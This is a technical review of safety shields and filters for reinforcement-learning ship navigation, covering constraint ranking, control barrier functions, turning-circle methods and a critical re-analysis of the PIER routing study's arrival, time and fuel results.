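Suppose a ship is sailing north with land to the east and waves above its limit to the west, and the strip of acceptable water between them is narrowing. Soon every action will break one constraint or the other. A shield that treats both violations as equally bad can then choose the more dangerous action. If holding course has a 30% chance of grounding the ship, and turning out to sea is certain to mean 7.5 m waves against a limit of 7 m, the shield holds course because that has the lower probability of a violation.

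The designer therefore has to rank the constraints in advance. One way is to compute two safe sets, one for land alone and one for land and waves together, and apply these rules in order:

1. If any actions are certain to keep the ship in the combined safe set, allow only those.
2. Otherwise, allow only actions that are certain to keep it in the land-only set, and choose the one with the lowest waves.
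3. If there are none of those either, choose the action that delays grounding longest, and alert the crew.

In this example, the shield turns the ship out to sea. The land-only set must still reflect how the ship handles in rough weather. A ship that makes 12 knots in calm water may be unable to get clear of the coast against a gale, so a set computed for calm water would include dead ends.

Avoiding land should not always come first. It clearly outranks a wave limit meant to reduce hull fatigue, but running onto soft mud may be better than staying in waves that could capsize the ship. The operator could set two wave limits, one for fatigue and a higher one for survival, and give the survival limit the same rank as avoiding land.

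Choosing the least bad action also requires a good measure of harm. PIER's measure leaves out waves from the side, so a rule that minimised it could turn the ship side-on to a gale. Crews usually keep the bow toward the waves at low speed instead. A shield for heavy weather needs a measure that includes rolling.

When no action meets the risk limit, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* allows the least risky action and any others whose risk is nearly the same. The allowed difference was one to five percentage points in its experiments, and five points of extra grounding risk would be far too much for a ship. Allowing similar actions leaves the policy some choice, but the guarantee doesn't cover these states because its proof assumes that a safe action always exists.

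#### Stopping and anchoring

A stopped ship drifts, so the shield should treat stopping as an action with its own drift. With the earlier limits of 1 knot for current and 0.5 knots for leeway, a ship that stops 9 miles from the coast could be ashore in six hours. If the model instead let a stopped ship stay where it was, every open state would be in the safe set, and the 10-mile inlet would no longer count as a dead end.

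Anchoring is better where it works. The designer could allow it only in cells with suitable depth and seabed, and only while wind and waves stay within limits at which the anchor should hold. If either is forecast to exceed its limit in eight hours, the ship must be able to leave before then, or the anchorage is a dead end.

Slow steaming is a third possibility. If a speed of 3 knots were added to the model, PIER's ship could reverse course in 5.2 miles instead of 12.5 in calm water. Some ships can't steer well that slowly, especially in strong wind, so the model's lowest speed has to be one at which the real ship can still be steered.

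#### Handing over to the crew

The crew can do things the policy can't, such as reversing the engine, turning within a mile or calling a tug. In the 10-mile inlet, an officer could turn the ship round. But if the shield raises the alarm only when all 21 actions fail, the ship is by then only 6 miles from the head of the inlet, half an hour away at 12 knots.

The safe-set algorithm can give an earlier warning if it stores the pass in which it deleted each state. On the small map, it deleted B3 heading east in the third pass, and a ship there has two moves left. With hourly steps, a ship in a state deleted in the fifth pass has at least four hours of open water left if it takes the right actions. A ship can end up in such a state even with a working shield, for instance if a new forecast shows that its way out is closed or the current is stronger than the assumed limit. The shield can then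 alert the crew at once, show how many hours remain, and meanwhile choose the actions that leave them the most time.

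## Filters that correct steering and speed between waypoints

A voyage shield checks the straight line between two waypoints, but no ship follows that line exactly, so a ship can run aground even when the line lies in safe water. A *safety filter* is a shield that works on a shorter time scale. It checks the thrust and steering that a policy or autopilot proposes, usually at least once a second, and changes them if they would bring the ship too close to a hazard. Most of the filters described here were designed to avoid other vessels and visible obstacles, not shallow water.

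### How a ship leaves a safe line

A ship needs room to turn. At speed $u$, with a maximum turning rate of $r_{\max}$ radians per second, the radius of its tightest circle is

$$R = \frac{u}{r_{\max}}$$

A ship moving at 8 m/s (about 16 knots) that can turn 0.03 radians (1.7°) per second has a turning radius of 267 m. Suppose the route turns 90° at a waypoint. If the ship starts its turn on reaching the waypoint, it comes out of the turn 267 m outside the new leg. If it starts 267 m early, it joins the new leg smoothly but passes 110 m inside the corner. A real ship swings wider because the turn takes time to build up after the rudder moves.

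Currents push the ship off the straight parts of the route too. A common steering method called line-of-sight guidance points the bow at a spot on the line a fixed distance $L$ ahead. In a steady cross-current $v_c$, the ship settles on a parallel track downstream, at an offset of

$$e = L \tan\left(\arcsin \frac{v_c}{u}\right)$$

With $L$ = 1,000 m and a current of 0.5 m/s (about one knot), the 8 m/s ship ends up 63 m off the line. Navigators call this distance the *cross-track error*. An autopilot can remove the steady offset by steering by the ship's course over the ground instead of its heading, but gusts and changing currents still push the ship off the line. Errors of this size can put a ship ashore in a channel 300 m wide, though they hardly matter with a one-mile margin.

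### The smallest safe correction

A *predictive safety filter* simulates the next few seconds or minutes before it passes a control on to the rudder and engine. It looks for a plan of $N$ steps that keeps the ship safe and begins with a control as close as possible to the proposed one:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_L \rVert_W^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = x(k),\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in X_f$$

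| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $u_L$ | The thrust and steering that the policy proposes |
| $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ | The planned controls, of which the ship carries out only $u_0$ |
| $W$ | Weights that set how costly a change in thrust is compared with a change in steering |
| $x_0 = x(k)$ | The plan starts from the ship's present position, heading and motion |
| $f$ | The model that predicts the ship's motion one step ahead |
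| $X$ | The permitted states, which are far enough from hazards and within speed limits |
| $U$ | The controls that the engine and rudder can deliver |
| $X_f$ | The terminal set, from which a known backup controller can keep the ship safe indefinitely |

The calculation resembles model predictive control, a standard method that also plans several steps ahead and replans at every step. But the filter is designed only to stay close to the policy's control, rather than to follow a given track.

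Without the terminal set, a 25-second plan could end with the ship just outside the safety margin, still heading for the rocks at full speed and with no safe way to continue. The terminal set serves the same purpose as the safe set on a voyage grid, but it can be much smaller because the ship only has to be able to reach it by the end of the plan.

The terminal set and backup controller also guarantee that if a valid plan exists now, one will exist at every later step, as long as the model is exact and the hazards move as predicted. After the ship carries out the first step of a valid 50-step plan, the remaining 49 are still valid, and the backup controller can add a new 50th step that stays in the terminal set.

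### A model ship among islands and traffic

Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, combined such a filter with a learned policy that sets a ship's thrust and turning force. They tested it in simulation on Cybership II, a 24 kg, 1:70 scale model of a supply ship. The filter plans 25 seconds ahead, in 50 steps of 0.5 seconds. The model ship's drag figures imply a top speed of about 0.58 m/s, so a plan covers at most 15 m. By the usual scaling rule for ship models, that corresponds to about 1 km and three and a half minutes for the full-size ship.

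The filter detects fixed obstacles with simulated lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. It draws an 8 m circle around each detected point and adds a 5 m safety distance. For other vessels, it receives their exact position, shape and velocity, and assumes they will hold their course and speed. The weights penalize a change in thrust 100 times as heavily as a comparable change in turning force, so the filter tends to steer round a hazard rather than slow down.

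The table gives the number of collisions in 100 test runs of each kind. The last three settings combine terrain from the Trondheim Fjord area in Norway with recorded ship tracks. For Agdenes and Sørbuøya, the paper reports better collision avoidance with the filter but gives the unfiltered results only in a chart.

| Setting | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random fixed obstacles | 2 | 0 |
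| Fixed obstacles and moving ships | 4 | 0 |
| The same, with currents and other disturbances | 5 | 0 |
| Trondheim, crossing the fjord through traffic | 17 | 0 |
| Agdenes, two-way traffic in a narrow entrance | More than 1 | 1 |
| Sørbuøya, hundreds of small islands | More than 2 | 2 |

The filter had its largest effect early in training. With fixed obstacles, the unfiltered policy crashed in about 40% of its runs during the first 200,000 of a million steps, while the filtered one never crashed. The comparison in traffic is less fair, as Vaaler and colleagues acknowledge, because the unfiltered policy had no direct information about other ships' velocities. A filter that used only lidar did not prevent every collision with moving ships during training.

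They also trained policies with the filter on and tested them with it off, among fixed obstacles. A policy penalised during training for getting close to obstacles avoided collisions in 99% of runs, compared with 94% for one penalised only when the filter corrected it and 23% for one with neither penalty. As with the simulated drone, a policy can come to depend on its filter unless its training also discourages dangerous choices.

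With the filter on, there were three collisions in the 300 runs with real terrain and traffic. At Agdenes, another ship was crossing safely ahead when it turned to starboard, toward the policy's ship. The filter had assumed that the other ship would go straight, and by then the policy's ship had too little thrust and turning ability to get clear. The other ships followed recorded tracks and did not try to avoid collisions, which makes this test harsher than real traffic in one respect. Vaaler and colleagues could not be certain of the collisions' exact causes because the settings are so complex.

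At Sørbuøya, the filter also kept some runs from reaching the destination, although the ship didn't collide with anything in those runs. The 8 m circles and the 5 m safety distance add up to 13 m on each side, so the filter blocks any channel narrower than 26 m (equivalent to 1.8 km for the full-size ship). This closed some passable routes, and the ship had to turn back and find another way round. The policy had rarely needed to do this in training and got stuck. A smaller margin would open more channels but leave less room for errors in the model and sensors.

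### Where the guarantee weakened

The filter that Vaaler and colleagues tested does not have the full guarantee of the equations above. One reason is that they made the safety distances *soft constraints*, so that the solver could always find an answer. If a gust pushes the ship 10 cm inside the 5 m limit, no plan can satisfy a hard constraint on its present position, and the solver returns no control at all. A soft constraint replaces the limit with

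$$d \ge d_{\text{safe}} - s, \qquad s \ge 0$$

where $d$ is the distance to the hazard and $s$ is the size of the violation, which adds a cost to the objective. The effect depends on the form of that cost. If it rises in proportion to $s$ and is steep enough, the solver breaks the limit only when it has no alternative. If it rises with the square of $s$, very small violations cost almost nothing, and the solver may accept one to stay closer to the policy's proposal. Another option is to keep the constraints hard and, when the solver finds no plan, carry out the rest of the last valid one.

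The terminal set is another weak point. Vaaler and colleagues' proof that the ship can stay in it covers only a linearised model, which replaces the curved relationships between forces and motion with straight lines. They linearised the model at full speed ahead and left out the nonlinear part of the water's resistance. But the set is meant to describe a ship that can remain within a short distance of one spot, which requires a much lower speed. They recommend testing the set against the full model and adjusting it until the ship stays inside.

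The filter also plans using an estimate of the present forces from wind and currents, not the worst that could occur. In the tests, currents reached about 20% of the ship's top speed. Because the filter makes the smallest possible change, it often waits until the last moment when its model still predicts a way out, and a small error can then cause a collision. Lidar detects islands but not shoals, so a ship would also need depth data from a chart to avoid grounding.

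### Slowing down before the shore

A *control barrier function* offers a simpler test that does not require a predicted trajectory. The designer chooses a function $h$ of the ship's state that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The filter then allows only controls for which

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The ship may approach the edge, but it has to do so more slowly as it gets closer.

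Suppose a ship is heading straight for a shore and must stay at least 200 m away. Let $h$ be its distance from the shore minus 200 m. Since $h$ falls at the ship's speed $v$, the condition becomes $v \le \gamma h$. With $\gamma$ = 0.01 per second, the limits are:

| Distance from shore | $h$ | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 800 m | 8 m/s |
| 600 m | 400 m | 4 m/s |
| 300 m | 100 m | 1 m/s |
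| 200 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

If a ship always sails at the limit, $h$ halves every 69 seconds but never reaches zero. The test vessel for autonomous water taxis described in *Solgenia* (2025) uses a similar rule. Once an obstacle is closer than a set distance, the vessel slows in proportion to the distance remaining, and it stops at a second, shorter distance.

The guarantee holds only if the ship can brake hard enough. A ship starting at 8 m/s must initially decelerate at 0.08 m/s² to follow the limits in the table. A ship that can decelerate at only 0.03 m/s² needs a $\gamma$ of at most 0.00375 and must start slowing 2.3 km from the shore.

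The engine also affects the ship's position only by changing its speed. Designers therefore often use a *higher-order* barrier function, which limits how quickly the closing speed can approach its permitted maximum. *Safe Sliding Mode Control for Marine Vessels Using High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2025) applies this method to a vessel in simulated wind, waves and current, based on measurements from the Mediterranean. The simulated disturbances act through the same channels as the controls, so the controls can oppose them directly. This assumption is generous for an ordinary cargo ship, which has a propeller and rudder but little means of pushing itself sideways at sea.

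### Why distance alone misjudges a slow-turning ship

Distance from a rock is a poor measure of danger for a ship that turns slowly, because it ignores whether the ship has room to turn away. Lee, Park and Kim (2025), in *Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Function for Efficient Collision Avoidance of Nonholonomic Vehicles*, instead draw the tightest circles the vessel could follow to the left and right at its present speed. As long as one of them clears the obstacle, the vessel can avoid it by turning. Their function is

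$$h = \max(h_{\text{left}}, h_{\text{right}}), \qquad h_{\text{side}} = d_{\text{side}} - (o + s + R)$$

where $d_{\text{side}}$ is the distance from the centre of that turning circle to the centre of the obstacle, $o$ is the obstacle's radius, $s$ is a safety radius and $R$ is the turning radius.

Suppose the 8 m/s ship with a turning radius of 267 m is heading straight for a rock and is 250 m from its centre. If the rock's radius and the safety radius add up to 100 m, a function based on distance alone still gives a margin of 150 m. But both turning circles already overlap the forbidden area by about a metre, so the ship can't turn clear at that speed. With $\gamma$ = 0.04, the distance filter would have started braking 300 m from the rock's centre, but this would have required a deceleration of 0.32 m/s², about ten times what the ship can manage.

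A filter based on distance can also be too cautious. Suppose the rock's centre is 150 m ahead and 150 m to starboard, and the ship will pass 50 m outside the forbidden area if it holds its course. The ship is closing at 5.7 m/s, but the distance filter allows only 4.5 m/s, so it slows the ship or turns it away. The turning-circle filter doesn't change the course, because the left turning circle clears the forbidden area by 76 m and that clearance is shrinking at 2.7 m/s, below the limit of 3.0 m/s.

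Lee and colleagues tested the idea on the water with a 1.35 m catamaran at a target speed of 0.9 m/s. They built each barrier function into a predictive controller with a two-second horizon and measured how long the boat took to reach its target. Sideways slip makes a boat travel in a different direction from its heading, so they calculated the circles from the boat's speed and course over the ground.

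| Trial | Distance | Turning circles |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacle | 45.4 s | 41.0 s |
| Obstacle approaching head-on | 42.2 s | 38.8 s |
| Overtaking a slower obstacle | 46.8 s | 40.7 s |

In tests with the fixed obstacle, a controller with a plain minimum-distance limit found no way around it when planning five seconds ahead. When planning ten seconds ahead, it found a way around but turned late and abruptly.

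A second paper, *Efficient COLREGs-Compliant Collision Avoidance using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Function* (Lee, Park and Kim, 2025), turns the method into a filter that can correct any controller. The filter uses the left and right turning circles separately, so it can make the ship pass on the side the collision regulations require. In a simulation with six other ships, each decision took 0.14 milliseconds on average, compared with 23 milliseconds for model predictive control. The filter's cross-track error averaged 440 m, compared with 391 m for model predictive control, and reached 992 m. A filter that avoids traffic can therefore use up more than half of a voyage shield's one-mile margin, so the voyage shield should check the route again from the ship's new position.

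Coastlines are harder for this method than single rocks. Suppose a left turn clears one rock and a right turn clears another, but neither turn clears both. If the filter uses a separate function for each rock, and each function takes the better of the two turning circles for that rock, both functions are positive even though the ship has no safe turn at its present speed. A coastal filter therefore has to check each turning circle against all the nearby land at once.

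### Worst-case currents, depth data and trials afloat

Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. In *Safe Robust Predictive Control-based Motion Planning of Automated Surface Vessels*, Ahmadi, Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni (2025) represent the banks of an inland waterway as barrier functions and plan for a range of disturbances. Each bank is a straight line, and the required clearance is half the vessel's diagonal. The controller minimizes a combined measure of distance from the target and changes in control, and it plans for the disturbance that increases this measure most. That disturbance may not be the current that pushes the vessel closest to the bank, so a robust filter should check the constraints against every disturbance in the range. They tested the method in simulation and left to separate work the proof that a valid plan always exists.

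Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, instead use a shield that learns a model of the system's motion, including how uncertain each prediction is. Their work covers general control tasks, not ships. The shield allows the policy's action only if a backup controller could then, with high probability, return the system to a known safe set within a fixed number of steps. The failure probabilities allowed at each step have to add up to the total allowed. A filter that acts every half second makes 7,200 decisions an hour, so an hourly limit of 0.1% leaves about one in seven million per decision. Goodall and Belardinelli also assume that the backup controller and its safe set are available from the start, whereas Vaaler and colleagues had proved the safe set only for a simplified model.

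*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) uses depth data to cover shoals with circles, using as few as possible and closing off as little navigable water as possible. The method then treats each circle as a fixed obstacle and picks the safe velocity closest to the intended one. A program checks the coverage only at points on a grid, so a margin is needed to account for the gaps between points.

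If no velocity is safe, Patil and colleagues' method orders the ship to stop. Because ships respond slowly, the method also limits how much the velocity can change per step, so the ship may keep moving at an unsafe velocity for several steps after the order. They tested the method in simulated encounters between ships. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) also combines grounding and collision risk, in a simulated approach to the harbour of Kristiansund, Norway. Its method updates the whole route as another vessel moves, so it is a planner rather than a filter.

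Physical trials have mostly used small craft and focused on encounters with other vessels. *Staying on Spec* (2026) describes laboratory tests with model vessels at 0.1 m/s, in still water and in waves. A monitor predicts the positions another vessel could reach and triggers an evasive manoeuvre when an encounter becomes critical. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) uses barrier functions to limit controls such as thruster speed on uncrewed boats.

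*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) reports trials with three uncrewed boats and a crewed one. It concludes that a safety filter alone is not the best approach, because the boats resolved encounters more efficiently when their controllers also followed the collision regulations.

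## What shields do to arrival, time, fuel and wave exposure

A shield usually makes a ship's route longer, because it rules out water that the policy would have used. It can also help a ship reach port by blocking a choice that would have ended the voyage. A combined score, such as the return that Vaidheeswaran and colleagues report for MariNav, does not separate these effects, so each needs its own measurement.

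### How a shield changes a route

| Effect | What happens | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | The ship goes round water that the shield has closed | Extra distance and time, compared with an unshielded voyage from the same start in the same weather |
| Lost channel | The shield closes a passage the ship could have used | Arrival rate on each route with the shield on and off |
| Oscillation | The policy keeps turning toward a hazard and the shield keeps turning the ship away | Total change of heading per hour |
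| Rescue | The shield blocks a choice that would have ended the voyage | Number of voyages that finish only with the shield on |

Detours in open water often add little distance or time. On a straight 100-mile passage, moving the midpoint 5 miles offshore adds 0.5 miles, or two and a half minutes at 12 knots. Moving it 20 miles offshore adds 7.7 miles, or about 38 minutes. The size of the detour depends on how strict the shield is. In the lava tests of Pranger and Könighofer, the risk limit determined how far the shield kept the policy from the lava.

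Losing a channel can be far worse, because there may be no other way through. This happened to some of Vaaler and colleagues' simulated ships among the islands at Sørbuøya. Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024) found a similar problem in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, where simulated wheeled robots learned to drive to a series of goals. A fixed shield prevented every collision, but in the two harder layouts, which included L-shaped walls, its robots reached fewer goals than those trained with any other method.

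Dawood and colleagues propose a shield that adjusts how strongly it avoids each obstacle. Agents using it reached more goals than those using the fixed shield, with close to zero collisions. The main measure in the study is goals divided by collisions, with zero collisions counted as one. It therefore ranks 1,000 goals with 10 collisions (a ratio of 100) above 50 goals with none (a ratio of 50). That ranking makes no sense when a collision means a ship running aground, so a routing study should report arrivals and groundings separately.

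Researchers can easily miss oscillation if they only count interventions. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) flew a small drone whose controller kept trying to go past a position limit. They compared a standard filter, which makes the smallest possible correction at each step, with one that minimises corrections over the next ten steps. The standard filter let the drone swing back and forth near the limit.

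| Average per flight | Standard filter | Ten-step filter |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections, out of 497 steps | 76 | 194 |
| Largest correction | 0.46 m | 0.30 m |
| Overall size of corrections | 2.96 m | 2.03 m |
| Swing near the limit | 16.3 cm | 3.6 cm |

Flight was much smoother with the ten-step filter, but the filter intervened two and a half times as often because it started correcting earlier. Judged by the number of interventions, it would have seemed the worse filter. Oscillation adds distance to a ship's route. A ship that alternates between 30° to port and 30° to starboard of its intended course sails 15% farther than one that holds the course.

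A shield can also prevent many collisions with little change in arrivals. *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) simulated ships in four anchorage areas off Singapore. The basic policy, trained to imitate recorded ships, steers a cargo ship or tanker every ten seconds. A safety layer replaces the policy's planned actions if they would lead to a collision, assuming that nearby ships hold their course and speed. The layer cut the share of voyages with collisions from 20–45% to 1–3%, while the arrival rate changed by between −0.5 and +3.8 percentage points.

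That layer adds few arrivals, but arrivals don't show its effect on collisions, because the simulation continues after a collision and a ship can hit another and still arrive. In one area the unshielded policy arrived on 93% of voyages and had a collision on 45%, so at least 38% of voyages had both. Some of the gain in arrivals may be unrelated to safety, because the layer also takes over when the policy makes little progress near its goal.

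Pham and colleagues also separate late voyages from failed ones. A simulated ship is on time if it comes within 100 m of its goal no more than 100 seconds later than the real ship did. The simulation then runs for up to 50 more minutes to show whether a ship that missed the deadline arrives late or not at all. A routing study could use the same method to tell whether a ship took a long detour or could no longer get through a channel.

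### PIER with and without its shield

Bora and colleagues tested PIER on seven routes in the Gulf of Mexico, with weather from every month of 2023. They simulated ten voyages per route per month, for a total of 840 per method, and varied the starting time, position, heading and speed. They then removed one component at a time.

| Version | Arrived | Mean time | Mean wave exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
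| Full PIER | 700 (83.3%) | 45.9 h | 56.3 |
| No shield | 643 or 646 (about 77%) | 47.3 h | 59.3 |
| No physics-based inputs | 652 (77.6%) | 49.0 h | 60.2 |
| No wave-risk inputs | 659 (78.5%) | 49.3 h | 60.3 |
| No A* routes in the training data | 675 (80.4%) | 46.1 h | 58.1 |

The number of arrivals without the shield is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The table gives 643 arrivals, which is 57 fewer than the full version. But it also gives a rate of 76.9% and a loss of 54 arrivals, both of which match 646. Another method in the paper has 643 arrivals, so the 643 here may be a copying error.

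Either way, the shield's effect on arrivals is probably real. If the voyages were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 16 arrivals between two versions. But the evidence is weak for Bora and colleagues' claim that the shield is the most critical component. Removing it reduced arrivals by only six to nine more than removing the physics-based inputs did, which is well within chance.

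The results for individual routes show where the shield helped. Each route had 120 voyages.

| Route | Mean time with shield | Arrived without shield | Arrived with shield | Great circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brownsville to Key West | 71.1 h | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Galveston to Key West | 62.7 h | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Corpus Christi to Galveston | 13.2 h | 62% | 84% | 92% |
| Port Arthur to Mobile | 47.1 h | 2% | 12% | 0% |

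Bora and colleagues write that the shield and the physics-based inputs matter most on the two Key West routes. They describe these routes as the longest and say that small heading errors build up over many steps. Their figures contradict this for the shield, since every voyage on those routes arrived even without it. About 40 of the extra arrivals came from the two coastal routes in the lower half of the table.

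The shield may have raised coastal arrivals by stopping ships from running into land, or through its fallback rule, which favours progress toward the destination. On a short coastal route, that rule amounts to a second controller that steers for port.

The Corpus Christi results fit the second explanation. The policy alone arrived on 62% of voyages, while great-circle routing, which follows the shortest path, arrived on 92%. Almost any rule that steered for Galveston more often would have helped this policy. Researchers could check this by rerunning the test with a fallback that chooses a safe action at random. If arrivals fell back toward 62%, most of the gain came from steering for port. A count of groundings in the unshielded runs would also help, but the comparison lists only arrivals, time and exposure.

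### Why the shielded voyages look faster and calmer

With the shield on, the average voyage was 1.4 hours shorter and had 3.0 points less wave exposure. These averages include only completed voyages, so they also depend on which ships arrived. Without the shield, about 27 fewer ships completed the 13-hour trip to Galveston, and losing those short trips raises the average voyage time without the shield even if every other voyage stays the same.

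The per-route figures show how large this effect is. Suppose the shield changed nothing except that about 27 more ships reached Galveston and 13 more reached Mobile. Taking those 40 voyages out of the shielded results gives:

| | With shield | With shield, minus 40 coastal voyages | Without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 45.9 h | 47.2 h | 47.3 h |
| Mean wave exposure | 56.3 | 58.5 | 59.3 |

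The change in which voyages are counted therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in time and about three-quarters of the difference in wave exposure. The other 14 to 17 lost arrivals were on three routes to Tampa. If most of them were on the two shorter routes, they would account for the rest of the difference in exposure. The results give no good evidence that the shield made any individual voyage faster or calmer.

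Including failed voyages in the averages creates a different bias, because voyages that end early can lower average distance, time and fuel use. For this reason, *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark for robots that travel between buildings, does not treat a shorter average path as better. In PIER's tests in an invented island basin, a version trained without A* routes failed on one route after 6 hours and 5.5 tonnes of fuel, while the full version completed it in 16 hours with 16.1 tonnes.

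PIER's main comparison with other methods seems to include failed voyages. It lists a mean time of 70.8 hours and a standard deviation of 140 for a method that arrived only three times. Three voyage times with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 123 hours, so the figures must cover other voyages. The full version of PIER has a wave exposure of 53.2 in that comparison and 56.3 in the component tests. This difference is as large as the one between the versions with and without the shield.

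A fairer method is to run each voyage twice from the same start in the same weather, once with the shield on and once with it off. Researchers can then compare time and fuel on the voyages that both versions complete, and list separately those that only one completes. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) makes a similar comparison for robots, using the 87% of test runs that all six versions finished. Comparing only the voyages that both versions complete leaves out the hardest ones, so the separate list is essential.

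Another option is to combine arrival and efficiency in one score. Robot researchers often use success weighted by path length,

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{L_i}{\max(L_i, P_i)}$$

where $N$ is the number of voyages, $S_i$ is 1 if voyage $i$ arrives and 0 if it fails, $L_i$ is the length of a reference route and $P_i$ is the distance actually travelled. Suppose the reference route is 100 miles. If seven of ten unshielded ships arrive after 100 miles each, the score is 0.70. If eight of ten shielded ships arrive after 110 miles each, it is 0.73, so the extra arrival outweighs the detours.

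Path length is a poor measure for ships, though, because a longer route around a storm can be quicker. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, robots that could turn while moving took longer paths than those that had to stop and turn, but finished much sooner. A ship's score should use time or fuel instead of distance.

### How often the shield stepped in

The island basin had three routes, which went across open water, through a corridor past a peninsula, and through a storm. The full version of PIER completed all three, and the shield intervened only once in 49 hourly decisions, on the storm route. The shield therefore had no effect on the ship's track on the other two routes, where the time and fuel resulted from the policy alone.

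A low count like this is a good sign only if the shield's check is sound, because a shield that never detects danger never intervenes. High counts can also mislead. The 291 to 293 interventions on the two routes that the version without wave-risk inputs failed may have come from one long standstill on each route, not hundreds of separate episodes. A useful report would give the number of episodes, how long each lasted, how far the shield changed the heading, and whether the ship arrived.

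The basin tests also compared versions with and without the shield, but the full version trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), while the versions with a component removed trained for 100. Bora and colleagues also tested the full version after 100 epochs, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Version | Open water | Corridor | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shield, 200 epochs | 16 h | 16 h | 17 h |
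| With shield, 100 epochs | 15 h | Failed | Failed |
| Without shield, 100 epochs | 15 h | 19 h | Failed |

With equal training, the unshielded version completed two routes and the shielded version completed one. This is the opposite of the Gulf result, but the evidence is weak because the table gives only one result per route. The shield may have blocked the corridor, or the two policies may have learned slightly different things. The tests do show that much of the full version's success came from its extra training.

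Both 100-epoch versions completed the open-water route, and the shield made almost no difference there. Each version used 12.0 tonnes of fuel, and wave exposure was 2.61 with the shield and 2.63 without it.

### What the policy contributes

The main benefit Bora and colleagues claim for PIER is avoiding extremely wasteful voyages. They compared its estimated CO2 emissions with those of great-circle routing on five routes, counting only voyages that arrived.

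| CO2 per voyage | PIER | Great circle |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 216.9 t | 218.2 t |
| Mean | 171.6 t | 189.8 t |
| Worst voyage | 470.8 t | 1,560.4 t |
| Voyages above 1.5 times the median | 0.5% | 4.8% |

PIER saved less than 1% of fuel on a typical voyage. Mean fuel use fell 10%, mostly because PIER avoided a few very bad voyages. PIER ran with its shield on, and the component tests don't report fuel use, so we can't tell directly from them whether the shield or the policy prevented those voyages.

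Judging by its voyage times, PIER's policy seems to avoid extreme fuel use without the shield's help. In PIER's simulation, fuel use per hour can't exceed the rate at full speed, so a voyage that burns seven times the normal amount must also last several times as long. Without the shield, PIER's voyage times had a standard deviation of 21.0 hours. Differences in length between the routes account for almost all of that, so there can't have been more than a few extremely long voyages.

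The policy's other advantages are harder to establish. The main comparison includes a simple rule called "greedy goal", which steers the ship toward the destination. The figures below seem to include failed voyages, as explained above.

| | PIER | Greedy goal |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Mean time | 45.6 h | 46.6 h |
| Standard deviation of time | 26.4 h | 42.5 h |
| Fuel index | 78.5 | 78.8 |
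| Wave exposure | 53.2 | 51.7 |

PIER's voyages varied less in length than the simple rule's, but the simple rule had slightly lower wave exposure, and the two methods were otherwise close. PIER's lead of 15 arrivals could easily be due to chance. Without its shield, PIER arrived less often than the simple rule. Researchers would need to run both the policy and the simple rule with and without the same shield to separate the policy's effect from the shield's. If the shielded rule matched PIER, an operator would have little reason to use a learned policy.

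Bora and colleagues also compare PIER with real ships that sailed from Mobile to Tampa, and find that emissions varied 23 times as much among the real ships as under PIER. That figure is based on four voyages, and one looks like a data error. The ship supposedly emitted 918 tonnes while covering 397 miles in 71 hours, an average of 5.6 knots. Under the paper's fuel formula, emissions that high would require speeds of at least 34 knots at some point, far too fast for a cargo ship.

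### PIER and A* when forecasts are wrong

Bora and colleagues compared PIER with the wave-avoiding A* planner on three routes, adding increasing errors to the wave heights in the planner's forecasts.

| Forecast error | A* arrivals | A* wave exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 3.7 |
| Typical of 24 hours ahead | 72% | 7.9 |
| Typical of 48 hours ahead | 77% | 8.9 |
| Typical of 72 hours ahead | 85% | 12.1 |
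| Typical of 96 hours ahead | 88% | 14.1 |
| "Random" | 92% | 16.7 |

PIER arrived on 93% of voyages with a wave exposure of 22.9, whatever the forecast error. These results didn't change because the test added errors only to forecasts, which PIER doesn't use. Errors in the ship's own weather readings would be a harder test for both the policy and its shield.

The abstract of the PIER paper states that A*'s protection from waves gets 4.5 times worse under realistic forecast errors, but that figure is for the "random" forecasts. With errors typical of a 48-hour forecast, exposure was 2.4 times as high as with a perfect forecast. The test made the "random" forecasts by multiplying the true wave heights by a random factor, so an area with 4 m waves still looked rougher, on average, than one with 1 m waves. This may partly explain why A* still had 27% less exposure than PIER.

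With a perfect forecast, A* had lower wave exposure, but its voyages emitted 95 tonnes of CO2 on average, against 84 for PIER, and a quarter of them never arrived. As forecast errors grew, A* could no longer identify the areas to avoid, so it took more direct routes and arrived more often. A planner set to balance time, fuel and waves came much closer to PIER on fuel. On the five routes in the CO2 comparison, it averaged 175.5 tonnes with a perfect forecast, against PIER's 171.6, and none of its 60 voyages exceeded 1.5 times the median. PIER therefore avoids wasteful voyages better than great-circle routing does, but may not do so better than a good planner.

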